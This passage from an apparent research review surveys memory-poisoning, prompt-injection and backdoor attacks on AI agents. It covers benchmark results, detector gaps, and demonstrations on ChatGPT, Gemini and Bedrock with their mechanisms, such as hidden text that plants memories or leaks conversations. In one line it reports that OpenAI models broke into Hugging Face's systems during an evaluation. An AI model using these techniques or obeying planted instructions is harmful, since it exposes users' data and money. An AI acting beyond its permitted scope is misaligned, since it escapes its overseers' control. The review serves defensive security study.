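The other choice is how the agent reads its memory. HERMES copies its saved memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, so a planted note is always in the model's context. OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model calls a search tool, so the model may never retrieve a planted note.

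HERMES remembers more and looks things up automatically because both make an agent more useful on long tasks. The study did not vary these two choices one at a time, however, so other differences between the agents may have contributed.

Testing only one model is a more serious limitation. Pulipaka and colleagues found that, with the same general memory design, models wrote from 6.5% to 97% of false memories about actions. HERMES might look much safer with a model at the lower end of that range. MPBench also simplifies email, Slack and web tasks by giving the agent the attacker's text in a block labelled as untrusted external data. Real tools may not add this label, so the rates could be higher in practice.

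### What detectors miss

Dash and colleagues also tested four prompt-injection detectors on MPBench, first unchanged and then, for three, after retraining or adapting them for memory poisoning. One, PromptArmor, is a detection method that shares its name with the security company. The researchers grouped the attacks by whether the text contains a recognisable sign, such as an order or heavy repetition, or looks like ordinary content:

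| Detector | Attacks with explicit signs caught | Plausible-looking attacks caught | Harmless text flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 52% | 18% | 0.3% |
| DataFilter | 29% | 11% | 53% |
| CommandSans | 68% | 28% | 45% |
| PromptArmor | 84% | 43% | 1% |
| PIGuard, retrained | 48% | 47% | 5% |
| CommandSans, retrained | 73% | 43% | 9% |
| PromptArmor, adapted | 74% | 42% | 3% |

DataFilter flagged harmless text more often than attacks of either kind. PromptArmor was the best of the unchanged detectors. Retraining helped PIGuard catch more of the plausible-looking attacks, but no version of any detector caught half of them.

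Torres and colleagues found a wider gap with their own attacks, each of which they wrote both as an order and as polite information. PromptArmor, running on a ChatGPT model, caught 85% of the orders and 6% of the polite versions. DataFilter caught no attacks in either style.

A false statement need not contain anything suspicious. "Our bank details have changed" is a normal sentence in a supplier's email. Whether it is an attack depends on whether it is true and who sent it, which a detector cannot determine from the text alone.

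### Records that survive selection or work in combination

Two unrelated 2026 papers are called *MemPoison*, and each examines a way around checks on what enters memory. The one by Hongtao Wang and colleagues studies attacks on memory software that extracts a few facts from each conversation and rewrites them, which greatly weakens earlier attacks. For example, MINJA succeeded only 1–26% of the time on three such systems, because they tended to discard or split up the chain of reasoning it plants.

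On the same systems, the new attack succeeded 77–95% of the time. It puts the trigger and the false claim in a sentence that makes sense only if both stay together. It also makes the trigger look like the name of a person, place or organisation, because models usually copy names exactly when they summarise. When the researchers joined the same trigger and claim without a connecting sentence, the attack failed completely on Mem0, one of the systems.

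This attacker can plant the entry through a document, but needs more than the attackers in the other 2026 studies. As in AgentPoison, the attacker must optimise a trigger with white-box access to an embedder, and the trigger must appear again later, in the user's request or in something else the agent reads. Pulipaka and colleagues' attacker does not have to meet either requirement.

*MemPoison*, by Gao and colleagues, is a benchmark of 1,227 cases, some of which involve records that are harmful only in combination. An attacker might tell the office assistant in three separate emails that a supplier has two accounts, that payments to the newer one clear faster, and what the newer account's number is. None of these looks like an instruction to redirect money. The benchmark compares such cases with single false records and with dormant ones that wait for a particular task:

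| Defence | Single false record | Harmful in combination | Dormant until a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 52% | 77% |
| Check each new record for consistency | 5% | 23% | 28% |
| Ask a model to judge each new record | 12% | 22% | 19% |
| Several defences together | 4% | 12% | 14% |

The percentages are how often the agent gave the attacker's intended response, averaged over ten models. Removing the planted records turned 89–96% of the corrupted responses into correct ones, so ordinary mistakes explain few of them.

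Checks made when a record is written to memory work less well on combined and dormant records, but they still prevent more than half of the corrupted responses. Gao and colleagues call these records a structural blind spot for such checks, which is a stronger claim than their results support. Attacks that use combined records also require the agent to retrieve all the pieces at once.

### Five memory systems over many sessions

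Most of these tests check memory once or twice after an attack. MemoryDojo, a benchmark by Yang and colleagues, tracks an agent over a long series of tasks. It has 155 trajectories, or sequences of sessions, built from AgentDojo's office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. The agent stays in one domain in 93 of them and moves between all four in 31. The other 31 use the same mixed tasks but start with a memory full of earlier conversations.

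The attacker adds text to one tool's output once, normally in the first session. The agent then does ordinary tasks, each in a fresh context, so the text can reach it only through memory. The attacker's goals include a small payment to a particular account and an email to a particular address, neither of which many agents would send by accident.

The researchers tried a plain version of each attack and an optimised one. For the second, a model revised the text using a description of the memory system and the results of trial runs on separate tasks. This attacker therefore knows more than Pulipaka and colleagues' attacker, including which memory software the victim uses. The results for the single-domain trajectories, with GPT-5.6 Luna and the optimised text, were:

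| Memory system | Attacks stored | Later tasks that retrieved the attack | Later tasks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted | Trajectories affected at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98% | 93% | 44% | 71% |
| Graphiti | 100% | 31% | 9% | 30% |
| Letta | 96% | 72% | 46% | 51% |
| Mem0 | 77% | 72% | 21% | 40% |
| Memora | 99% | 93% | 30% | 67% |

Graphiti stored every attack but had the lowest rate of later harm. It keeps the full text of each session, but a search returns only short facts about how people and things are related, and the attacker's instruction often isn't among them. Mem0 stored the fewest attacks because it extracts facts and drops the rest. A-MEM and Memora can return much of the original session, including the attacker's text.

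Optimisation raised the share of affected tasks by between 2 percentage points (Graphiti) and 31 (Letta). For Letta, it hardly changed how often the agent retrieved the attack, but it increased how often the agent followed what it retrieved from 24% to 64%.

With the optimised text, the agents did what the attacker wanted more often in a later task than in the session where they first read the text, so a test that ended with the first session would have missed most of the harm. For A-MEM, the rates were 44% in the later task and 19% in the first session.

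But the ranking of the memory systems depends on the model. With GPT-5.4-mini, Letta's share of affected tasks fell from 46% to 5%, while Memora's rose from 30% to 49%. The systems also returned different amounts of text, so the results compare complete products as configured rather than ways of organising memory. Graphiti's result is the most dependable because it had the lowest rate of affected tasks with all four models tested.

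### Persistence and propagation

A planted memory can return in two ways. In persistence, the agent retrieves an entry that the attack created or changed in the first session. In propagation, it retrieves a later entry that contains the attacker's content. For example, if the office assistant obeys a note to copy an outsider on an invoice, its record of that job may present the copying as normal practice. MemoryDojo leaves retrieved memories out of what it saves after each session, so the content spreads through the agent's words and actions, or through software that rewrites old entries.

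Yang and colleagues sorted every later session that retrieved the attack by which entries it had retrieved:

| Memory system | Original entries only | Later entries only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 37% | 13% | 50% |
| Graphiti | 63% | 18% | 20% |
| Letta | 46% | 1% | 53% |
| Mem0 | 54% | 4% | 42% |
| Memora | 48% | 12% | 40% |

Propagation played a part in 37–63% of these sessions, so deleting the original entry would often have left other copies. The range was 18–40% with the plain version of the attack. The researchers suggest that several agreeing entries can make an instruction look like an established rule. Success could also cause propagation, since an attack that succeeds more often leaves more records of itself.

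### After about 50 ordinary conversations

The trajectories described so far begin with an empty memory, which favours the attacker. In the last group the agent's memory already held an average of 48 conversations between a user and an assistant, none of them malicious. The fair comparison is with the same mixed-domain tasks without that history, not with the single-domain results:

| Memory system | Tasks that retrieved the attack, no history | With history | Affected tasks, no history | With history |
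|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 70% | 38% | 8.2% | 4.7% |
| Graphiti | 13% | 5% | 2.7% | 1.5% |
| Letta | 56% | 8% | 14.3% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 38% | 19% | 6.4% | 2.6% |
| Memora | 74% | 44% | 8.4% | 5.3% |

The history hardly changed how often the systems stored the attack. Pulipaka and colleagues also found that existing memories usually made little difference to whether an assistant wrote a new false one. The drop comes later, when the system selects which entries to include in the prompt. Six honest records had a similar effect in the re-test of MINJA, but two of those were about the victim, while the earlier conversations here were unrelated to the tasks.

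Letta was the most affected system when its store started empty, but the only one with no affected tasks when the store already held a long conversation history. It keeps a small core memory that is always in the prompt, and the attacker's text often got into that core when the store was empty. Yang and colleagues think the existing conversations changed what Letta promoted to the core. Its low rate may therefore depend on when the attack arrives. Without the long history, planting the text halfway through a single-domain trajectory instead of at the start cut Letta's share of affected tasks from 46% to 7%, while Mem0's rose slightly, to 25%.

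An attack that rarely succeeds on a single task can still succeed eventually if a user keeps the same memory for months. With the history in place, Memora's agent did what the attacker wanted in only 5.3% of later tasks, but at least once in 45% of trajectories.

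## Attacks and attempts seen outside the laboratory

Nearly all the success rates so far come from experiments, and evidence from real products and users is more limited. Researchers' demonstrations show that an attack can work on a commercial system, usually with the researcher playing the victim. Attempts found in the wild show that someone outside research wanted to use the method. Only an incident with confirmed harm shows that an attack worked on someone who had not agreed to take part.

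### Demonstrations on ChatGPT and Gemini

Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes an attack that Johann Rehberger, the blog's author, carried out on ChatGPT's Mac app in 2024. The attacker controls one web page or document, and the user only has to ask ChatGPT to look at it. Instructions in the text make ChatGPT save a memory, which is then included in every new conversation. Because of that memory, ChatGPT displays an invisible image from the attacker's server and puts the conversation into the image's address. Whenever the app fetches the image, the attacker receives the user's messages and ChatGPT's replies.

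OpenAI treated the false memory and the data leak as separate problems. In May 2024 Rehberger reported that a web page could plant false memories, and OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue. In June he submitted the full attack, including the leak. OpenAI fixed the leak in September by blocking the image route, which it had already restricted in the web version in December 2023. Web pages and documents could still write to memory after the fix, and tests on the public website by Pulipaka and colleagues showed that documents still could in 2026.

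Security companies have since found other weaknesses. In Radware's *ZombieAgent*, a shared file wrote an instruction into ChatGPT's memory. After that, ChatGPT leaked sensitive data before answering each of the user's questions. Tenable's *HackedGPT* lists seven vulnerabilities and techniques, including ways to extract private information from users' saved memories.

As a safeguard against this kind of attack, Gemini generally does not use sensitive tools, including its memory tool, while processing untrusted text. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* explains how Rehberger got around this by delaying the write. The user asks Gemini to summarise a document. Hidden text in the document makes Gemini end its summary with a question and an instruction to save certain false facts if the user replies in an ordinary way. When the user replies,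 Gemini treats the save as the user's own request. In the demonstration, Gemini saved to its memory that the user was 102 years old and believed the earth was flat. MPBench later included a similar delayed instruction.

This attack requires more of the victim, who has to continue the conversation. The victim could also spot it from the condition in the summary or from the notice Gemini displays whenever it saves a memory. Google rated the attack's likelihood and impact as low but left open the possibility of a fix. Techzine reports that Google had dealt with earlier data leaks much as OpenAI did, by restricting the links that carried data out without solving the underlying injection problem.

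### Unit 42's attack on an Amazon Bedrock agent

*When AI Remembers Too Much* describes an October 2025 attack on a travel assistant by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Unit 42 had built the assistant itself as a test on Amazon Bedrock Agents, a commercial service for running agents, and it had no customers. The attacker controlled a web page and had to persuade the user to give the assistant the page's address.

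When a session ends, Bedrock has a model summarise the conversation and saves the summary in the memory it keeps for that user. The page contained hidden text that imitated the markers around the conversation in the summariser's prompt. The model treated that text as part of its own instructions and copied the attacker's order into the summary. The user saw only a normal answer about national parks, because the hidden text targeted the summary, not the reply.

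Bedrock adds saved summaries to the agent's system instructions in later sessions, and developers can keep these summaries for up to a year. When the user returned days later to book a trip, the agent made the booking and also sent the details to the attacker's server, using the same tool it uses to read web pages. Each user had a separate memory, so the attack could not spread to other users.

Amazon replied that developers can easily prevent the attack by turning on the prompt-attack policy in Guardrails, Bedrock's set of filters. Unit 42 had left Guardrails off, and it agrees that the attack doesn't exploit a vulnerability in Bedrock itself. It reports no success rate and no test with Guardrails on, so the demonstration shows that a minimally protected agent can be poisoned this way, but not how often the attack succeeds or how well Amazon's remedy works.

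Such demonstrations had become frequent by July 2026, when *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported four on various agents within ten days, one involving poisoned memory.

### Companies that tried to plant recommendations

The clearest evidence that people outside research try to poison memory comes from marketing. In February 2026, Microsoft (2026) described a practice it calls AI Recommendation Poisoning. Some websites have a button that offers to summarise the page with AI. Clicking it opens the user's assistant with a prefilled request to summarise the page and also to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it in future.

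Microsoft reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies. The companies worked in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and legal services, and one sold security products. Some prompts asked the assistant to store passages of advertising copy.

All the companies were real businesses, and Microsoft found no hackers or scammers among them, partly because the 50 cases it counted were by definition attempts at promotion. Microsoft also traced the practice to freely available tools, including a software package that adds such buttons to a website. Fifty prompts are too few to support its conclusion that the technique is already widespread, particularly if many of the companies used the same few tools.

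The attacker only needs the user to click a link. The prompt then reaches the assistant as if the user had written it. Marking documents as untrusted protected some models well in Pulipaka and colleagues' tests, but it would not help here because the prompt does not arrive in a document.

Microsoft does not report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the memory, or whether any recommendation changed. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviours in its own Copilot. Its example of an executive who signs a contract worth millions on a poisoned recommendation is hypothetical. Laboratory rates such as those of Torres and colleagues can't supply this missing information, because they come from different agents and attacks.

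### TrapDoor and instructions in configuration files

TrapDoor, a criminal malware campaign, began on 22 May 2026. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attackers mainly targeted cryptocurrency and AI developers, publishing more than 34 malicious packages in three public software libraries. The packages stole passwords, cloud credentials and cryptocurrency wallets using ordinary code that did not need an AI model to work.

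The attackers also hid instructions in the configuration files that the coding agents Cursor and Claude Code read. An agent following these instructions would have run a supposed security scan that collected the developer's secrets and sent them out. Some of the packages created these files on the victim's computer. The attackers also proposed adding such files to popular open-source projects, including LangChain, which developers use to build agents. Socket, the security company that analysed the campaign, thinks the attackers were testing whether they could get poisoned files into projects through normal contributions.

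A configuration file works much like a poisoned memory, because the harness loads it at the start of each session and it can remain after the developer deletes the malicious package. But the attacker does not have to persuade the agent to write it. If the attacker submitted the file as a contribution, a human maintainer would have to accept it, but the attacker's code would not have to run on the victim's computer first.

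*TrapDoor Malware Exploits AI Coding Assistants to Steal Crypto and Credentials* (2026), an OECD incident database entry with an AI-generated description, classes the campaign as harm caused through hijacked assistants. But The Hacker News gives no example of an assistant that followed the instructions or a project that accepted the files. Matsuoka warns against combining evidence in this way, because proving each part of an attack doesn't show that the parts worked together. TrapDoor is good evidence of real malware and of an attempt to misuse coding agents, but not that the attempt succeeded.

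Attackers have also published malicious skills for agents. Matsuoka describes a 2026 study that examined 98,380 skills in two public registries and confirmed 157 as malicious, over half of them from one actor. The registries removed all 157. These figures don't show how many agents ran the skills.

### Meta's account-recovery assistant

The best-documented harm came from a much simpler attack, in which hackers took over Instagram accounts in spring 2026 by asking Meta's AI support assistant to connect an account to an email address they controlled. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that the assistant sent a code to the new address, which let the hackers reset the password. They used pro-Iranian images to briefly deface the accounts of the Obama White House and a senior US Space Force official. The hackers said the method failed on accounts with multi-factor authentication.

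Gizmodo, citing Meta's filing in Maine, reports that the breach lasted from 17 April to 31 May and affected 20,225 people. SecurityWeek describes these accounts as potentially affected, which seems right, because Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, gives 37 as an upper bound for that state. Some of the resets may have come from the accounts' owners.

The press reported that the hackers had tricked the assistant. Meta said in its letter that the assistant "functioned as intended" and blamed a bug in separate software, which failed to check that the email address belonged to the account. Meta has an interest in describing the incident this way, but the two descriptions are compatible, because the assistant passed on an illegitimate request that the separate software should have rejected.

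Torres and colleagues cite the incident as evidence that agents are easy to manipulate with false information. The evidence is weak, because a working check would have stopped the reset even if the assistant had been deceived. The incident also may not have been a jailbreak. Under Mia and colleagues' definition, that depends on whether the assistant had an explicit rule against such requests, and neither Krebs on Security nor Meta's letter mentions one.

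Nothing in Meta's letter suggests that the hackers changed the assistant's weights, memory or configuration. They used the current session, and the lasting damage was to the accounts.

Some other serious incidents from 2026 were not attacks on agents. In July, for example, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Matsuoka notes that the break-in involved neither a latent backdoor nor a prompt injection into the models.

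Memory poisoning was still mainly a subject of warnings in autumn 2026. *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026), published on 3 November, presents it as a threat that researchers are warning about. A single feature article can't rule out earlier attacks.

### Backdoors in model weights

The cases differ in where the attacker's text was held and in what the victim had to do:

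| Case | Part affected | What the victim did | Harm to real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2024 | Memory | Asked about a web page or document | None (demonstration) |
| Gemini, 2024 | Memory | Asked for a summary and replied to a question | None (demonstration) |
| Bedrock, 2025 | Memory | Gave the bot a link | None (demonstration) |
| Promotional links, 2026 | Memory, if the assistant saved the text | Clicked a button | Not measured |
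| TrapDoor, 2026 | Configuration files | Installed a package, or would have had to accept a contribution | Malware built to steal secrets; no reported theft through an AI assistant |
| Meta's assistant, 2026 | Current session | Nothing | Account takeovers |

None of these incidents is a confirmed backdoor trained into the weights of a publicly used agent model. Attackers have published malicious model files, which are easy to confuse with such backdoors. Matsuoka cites a report by the security company JFrog of about 100 harmful models on Hugging Face. One of them gave the attacker remote access to any computer that loaded it. The access came from ordinary code packaged with the model, which would have run regardless of what the model had learned.

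Matsuoka found no publicly documented case of a complete dormant attack by August 2026, but that covers only attacks that end in widespread destruction. It leaves open whether narrower attacks have occurred, such as a backdoor that leaks one company's files.

How much the lack of a confirmed case means depends on how likely people are to discover a backdoor. Suppose that n backdoored models are in use and that each has the same independent chance d of public discovery. The chance that none becomes known is

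(1 − d)ⁿ

With ten such models, the chance of discovering none would be about 0.1% if each had a 50% chance of discovery, and about 60% if each had a 5% chance. The absence of confirmed cases is therefore reasonable evidence against backdoors that often cause visible harm in popular models. It is much weaker evidence against backdoors triggered by a rare phrase or a future date, since ordinary use and testing would seldom activate them.

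Attackers may also have had little reason to try. Training a useful model and persuading people to adopt it take far more work than sending a link or chatting with a support assistant. If so, the absence of such attacks does not show that developers could keep a backdoor out.

A backdoor could be hard to recognise even after it has caused harm. Matsuoka points out that backdoored weights, poisoned memory and a prompt injection can all leave the same record of tool calls. An investigator can read a suspicious memory entry or configuration file, but to test for a backdoor they have to run the same weights with clean memory and configuration and find the trigger. A company that uses a hosted model can't inspect the weights, and the provider may have replaced that version by the time anyone investigates.

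## What each attack requires and what its success rate measures

The remedy for an attack depends on what the attacker changed. The table compares what the main attacks require, how long they last and what removes them. Here, removing an attack means stopping new harm, since no remedy can undo a payment or an email the agent has already sent.

| Attack | What the attacker writes | What the attacker knows | Who supplies any trigger | Attacker present at the harm? | How long the effect lasts | What removes it |
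|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadAgent | Fine-tuning data, and so the weights of a published model | Everything about the model they train | The attacker, in the agent's input or on a website | Only if they type the trigger themselves | As long as anyone uses the weights | Replacing the model (a little clean fine-tuning failed) |
| Environment poisoning | A web page or tool output that a teacher model reads | What the agent's inputs look like and which actions it can take | The page or tool, when the student model meets it | No | As long as anyone uses the student's weights | Retraining without the poisoned traces, or replacing the model |
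| AgentPoison | Entries in the agent's store | The embedder or a similar one, and roughly what the store holds | The attacker, through the agent's input | Usually | As long as the entries remain | Deleting the entries |
| MINJA | Ordinary requests to an agent with shared memory | Which term the victim will mention, and the agent's replies | The user, by mentioning the term | No | As long as the records remain | Deleting the records |
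| Document-borne memory poisoning | One email, page or document | Public information about the agent, and what its users tend to ask | The user, with a related request | No | As long as the memory remains | Deleting the memory and any copies the agent has made |
| Indirect injection | Text in something the agent reads | Often little about the user's task | Nobody | No, but the text must be in the prompt | Normally one session | Ending the session |
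| Direct jailbreak | The user's own request | The agent's replies | Nobody | Yes | Normally one session | Ending the session |

Boisvert and colleagues call the environment-poisoning attacker "gray-box". This attacker doesn't know the weights or the details of the training run, but must know which actions the agent's software accepts. Otherwise the teacher's malicious action would fail with a formatting error, and the student would at best learn to write unusable commands.

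The sender of a malicious invoice does not need to be active when the office assistant opens it, but an ordinary injection works only while the invoice is in the prompt.

### Why three categories are too few

Most of this research carries one of three labels: training-time, persistent-memory or black-box. They overlap, because they describe timing, duration and knowledge respectively.

AgentPoison changes no weights, so it is not a training-time attack. Its entries persist in the agent's memory, but the attack also requires white-box access to an embedder, which the label "persistent-memory" doesn't cover. The agent's main model can still be a black box. Chen and colleagues show that an attacker without access to the model's probabilities can estimate them by sampling its answers.

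Memory poisoning through documents is both black-box and persistent, so a security team that assumes black-box attacks end with the session would overlook it. Environment poisoning doesn't fit neatly into one threat model either, because it changes a model's weights without the attacker having access to them.

Chu describes attackers by their position, knowledge, goal and persistence. Position separates an outsider who can only publish content (as in document-borne poisoning), a user with limited rights (as in MINJA), and a supplier who can compromise a model or tool (as in BadAgent).

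Persistence is harder to classify because an attack's effect can last after the attacker has stopped acting. Chu defines a persistent attacker as one who runs a sustained campaign over several sessions. An attacker who writes a poisoned document acts only once, so they are not persistent under this definition, even though the effect is. Chu covers the effect in a separate classification by delay, and the table above likewise has separate columns for the attacker's presence and how long the effect lasts.

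### What the percentages count

These attacks have reported success rates from a few per cent to 100%, but the rates count different events in different sets of cases:

| Attack and setting | Reported rate | What counts as success | Cases included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document-borne poisoning, GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | The agent saves a false memory about conversation | All document tests |
| MINJA, all agents | 98.2% | The agent produces the false reasoning | The attacker's own questions |
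| Environment poisoning, two benchmarks | 92–100% | The agent sends data to the attacker's server | Tasks in which the agent meets the injected text |
| BadAgent, three tasks | 85–100% | The agent performs the covert operation | Tests with the trigger present |
| AgentPoison, three agents | 81.2% | Every retrieved example is poisoned | Requests with the trigger |
| Document-borne poisoning, six models | 60–89% | The agent performs or attempts the attacker's action | Related requests, with the false memory already in the prompt |
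| Plain attack on A-MEM in MemoryDojo | 21.0% | The agent does what the attacker wants | All later tasks, even if the agent never stored the attack |
| Conditional commands on OpenClaw | 13.8% | The agent's later behaviour reflects the planted instruction | Only attacks that the agent had stored |

The highest success rate, GPT-5.5's 99.8%, includes no harmful actions, whereas every success in the A-MEM result, one of the lowest, is an action the attacker wanted.

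The term "attack success rate" has different meanings in different papers. Dash and colleagues use it for the share of attacks that reach memory. Yang and colleagues use it for success in the session where the agent first reads the malicious text, before memory is involved. Wang and colleagues use it for the share of triggered tests in which the agent performs the harmful operation.

The meaning of "retrieval success rate" varies just as much. Yang and colleagues count every later session in which the memory system returns some of the attacker's content, while Dash and colleagues count only changes in the agent's behaviour after a successful write. OpenClaw's 13.8% for conditional commands is therefore better compared with A-MEM's 21.0% rate of harmful later tasks than with its 89.8% retrieval success rate. A-MEM stored nearly every attack, so leaving out the few failures would hardly change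 the 21.0%. This comparison removes most of the gap, and the remaining difference could come from the models or the tasks.

The papers also differ in what they count as a match. In MemoryDojo, Yang and colleagues accept a fragment that keeps only part of the attack's meaning. In MPBench, Dash and colleagues require the stored entry to carry the same instruction, so a memory that kept half of a malicious instruction could count as a failure there but a success in MemoryDojo. Chen and colleagues count a retrieval as successful only if every returned example is poisoned.

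### Multiplying the stages

The end-to-end rate is easier to interpret than the rate for any one stage. For an attack through memory it is

Pr(harm) = Pr(written) × Pr(retrieved | written) × Pr(used | written and retrieved)

The vertical bar means "given that". Multiplying the rates is valid if each covers only the cases that passed the previous stage, all come from the same system and mix of cases, and the harm can happen only through these stages. AgentPoison's published rates don't meet the last condition, because its agents sometimes produced the harmful effect without completing the earlier stages.

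The results for conditional commands on OpenClaw meet all three conditions. These are instructions that take effect when the user next agrees to something. OpenClaw stored 67.9% of them, and 13.8% of the stored ones later affected its behaviour:

0.679 × 0.138 ≈ 0.094

Of 1,000 attempts, about 679 would reach memory and 94 would affect a later session. Retrieval has no separate factor because Dash and colleagues measured retrieval and use together.

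Multiplying the writing rate by the share of stored instructions that later affect the agent can change which attack looks more dangerous. OpenClaw stored conditional commands almost four times as often as plain orders to remember something, but the two attacks are about equally likely to succeed end to end. It stored only 18.3% of the plain orders, and 44.2% of those later affected the agent, which gives an end-to-end rate of 8.1%.

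For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with an external memory manager, Pulipaka and colleagues measured the stages in separate tests. The manager wrote 5.5% of the false memories about actions. When the researchers supplied such memories themselves and a related request followed, the system retrieved 94% of them and the agent acted on 60% of those it retrieved:

0.055 × 0.94 × 0.60 ≈ 0.031

This is an estimate, because the later rates describe false memories in general, not just the few that Sonnet 4.6 let through. The researchers also followed the same cases from start to finish. Of 100 attacks with a related later request, three reached memory, and the agent retrieved and used all three. The end-to-end rate was again 3%, although the rates for the individual stages were quite different from those in the estimate. Three cases are too few to show whether the true rate of use is nearer 60% or 100%.

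The close agreement for Sonnet 4.6 is partly luck. Multiplying the published rates for GPT-5.5 in the same way gives 0.465 × 0.96 × 0.79, or about 35%, which underestimates by almost half the 65% measured in cases followed from start to finish. The main difference is in how often GPT-5.5 saved the false memories. It saved 79% of them in the followed cases, which is closer to its 91.5% with its own memory tool than to its 46.5% with an external manager. The "external memory manager" in the end-to-end results therefore seems only to have chosen which memories to retrieve.

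### Why averages can mislead

Multiplying averages can go wrong even when all the rates come from one system. Suppose that an attacker tries two goals 100 times each:

| | Written | Used, of those written | End-to-end successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal A | 80 | 16 (20%) | 16 |
| Goal B | 20 | 16 (80%) | 16 |
| Both goals | 100 of 200 (50%) | 32 of 100 (32%) | 32 of 200 (16%) |

The average of the two usage rates is 50%, and multiplying it by the 50% writing rate gives 25%. The true rate is 16%. The right factor is 32%, because most of the memories that get written are for goal A, which the agent seldom acts on. In general, if w and u are the writing and usage rates for each goal, and the attacker tries all goals equally often,

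average(w × u) = average(w) × average(u) + covariance(w, u)

The covariance is negative when the goals that are easiest to write are the hardest to use, as in this example.

Pulipaka and colleagues found that false memories that would leak private data were among the hardest to plant, and Sonnet 4.6 almost never saved them with its own tool. Once such a memory was in the prompt, however, Sonnet 4.6 acted on it 44% of the time, compared with 33% for all false memories about actions. Across the six models, agents acted on false memories in 90% of server-administration tests but only 9% of tests involving social media. An overall usage rate may therefore be a poor guide to how often agents act on false memories in a particular setting.

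Multiplying average success rates can also make an attack look weaker than it is. Across OpenClaw and HERMES, Dash and colleagues report average rates of 50.5% for writing and 41.1% for later effects, which multiply to 21%. Multiplying the two rates for each attack before averaging in the same way gives 24%. This figure is higher because HERMES was more vulnerable than OpenClaw at both stages, which makes the covariance between the two rates positive.

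The success rate also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets for each goal. Pulipaka and colleagues calculated a second set of end-to-end rates, in which a goal counted as written if at least one of several wordings worked. For actions with a related request, Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 3% to 8%. The higher figure applies when an attacker can send several versions of a document rather than just one.

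### Harm in one session and over many

An end-to-end rate usually covers one later request, but a planted memory can affect many. MemoryDojo measures both immediate and later effects. In its single-domain tests with A-MEM, GPT-5.6 Luna and the plain version of the attack, the agent did what the attacker wanted in 25.3% of first sessions and 21.0% of later tasks.

If a fraction r of later tasks is affected, the expected number of affected tasks among the next n is

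expected affected tasks = n × r

Over ten later tasks, the expected number of harmful actions is 10 × 0.210, or 2.1. An attack that ended with the first session would cause an average of 0.25, so memory adds about eight times as many harmful actions, even though each later task is slightly less likely to produce one. The total from later tasks exceeds the first session's after two tasks.

The same calculation for other A-MEM tests gives very different totals:

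| Test | First session | Later tasks affected | Expected in ten later tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain attack, one domain | 25.3% | 21.0% | 2.1 |
| Optimised attack, one domain | 19.4% | 44.0% | 4.4 |
| Mixed domains, memory already full of ordinary conversations | 8.1% | 4.7% | 0.5 |

Optimisation made the attack slightly less successful at first but more than doubled its later harm. With a full memory, the expected harm was much smaller, but later tasks still accounted for more of it than the first session did.

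The formula does not require the tasks to be independent, and they clearly weren't. With the plain attack, only 45.7% of trajectories had any affected later task. The 93 single-domain trajectories contain 802 sessions, of which 709 come after the first, or 7.6 per trajectory. An affected share of 21.0% means an average of 1.6 affected tasks per trajectory, or about 3.5 if only the affected trajectories are counted. Over half the users in such a situation would see no later harm, while the others would see it repeatedly. The overall average is useful for estimating total harm across many users, but it does not describe what a typical user would experience.

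A constant rate is also only an approximation. In the longer mixed-domain trajectories, the affected share fell for A-MEM, Graphiti, Mem0 and Memora between the first ten sessions after the attack and those more than 30 sessions later, while Letta's stayed at about 15%. Multiplying an early rate by hundreds of future tasks would therefore overstate the harm for most of these systems.

An attacker without access to memory could try to match this total by repeating the injection. Ten emails, each with a 25% chance of success, would cause an average of 2.5 harmful actions. But the attacker would have to get each email in front of the agent, and each would give the user or a filter another chance to notice the attack. An attacker who uses persistent memory doesn't have to repeat the injection, which matters most when they get only one chance to place text.

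### The dispute over realistic attackers

Researchers disagree about how much access an attacker should have in an experiment. Dash and colleagues object to assuming direct access to memory, and they also rule out attackers who can act as users or who know which model the agent uses. Pulipaka and colleagues chose not to compare their attack with AgentPoison or MINJA because those need access to the store or a series of interactions, while their own attacker has one document and one attempt.

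The main argument for studying weak attackers is that they far outnumber strong ones. Boisvert and colleagues make a similar case for studying environment poisoning, since the attacker in earlier poisoning studies had direct access to the training pipeline. Known attempts outside the laboratory also tend to rely on simple access, such as a link that a user clicks or a message to a support assistant.

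Weak access does not mean a simple attack, however. Pulipaka and colleagues tested an older method that hides the false memory in a made-up user review, alongside the wording they had found by automated search. Both need only a document. These are the shares of false memories about conversation that each model saved with its own tool:

| Model | Made-up review | Optimised wording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.0% | 99.4% |
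| GPT-5.5 | 4.2% | 99.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 64.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.4% | 88.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 62.8% | 95.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.0% | 96.2% |

GPT-5.5 looks almost immune in one column and almost defenceless in the other, although the attacker has the same access in both. Most of the difference here came from the attacker's effort, which a threat model leaves out if it lists only access. A casual attacker might do no better than the made-up review, but someone who found the optimised wording could share it, and others could use it without repeating the search.

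One argument for assuming a stronger attacker is that secrecy often protects less than it seems to. AgentPoison's triggers also worked on a closed OpenAI embedder, which is good evidence against relying on a private embedder for protection, although the attacker must still meet the attack's other requirements.

BadAgent's white-box requirement isn't a major obstacle either, because the attacker needs access only to their own copy of a public model. But the experiments measure how well the backdoor works after someone adopts that copy, not how likely anyone is to adopt it.

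Strong attackers are most useful for testing defences. Pulipaka and colleagues built their study around a realistic outsider, and the refined instruction nearly stopped their original attack on Kimi K2.6. The same instruction failed most of the time against an attack adapted to it, so the study still needed a better-informed attacker to show that the defence was unreliable.

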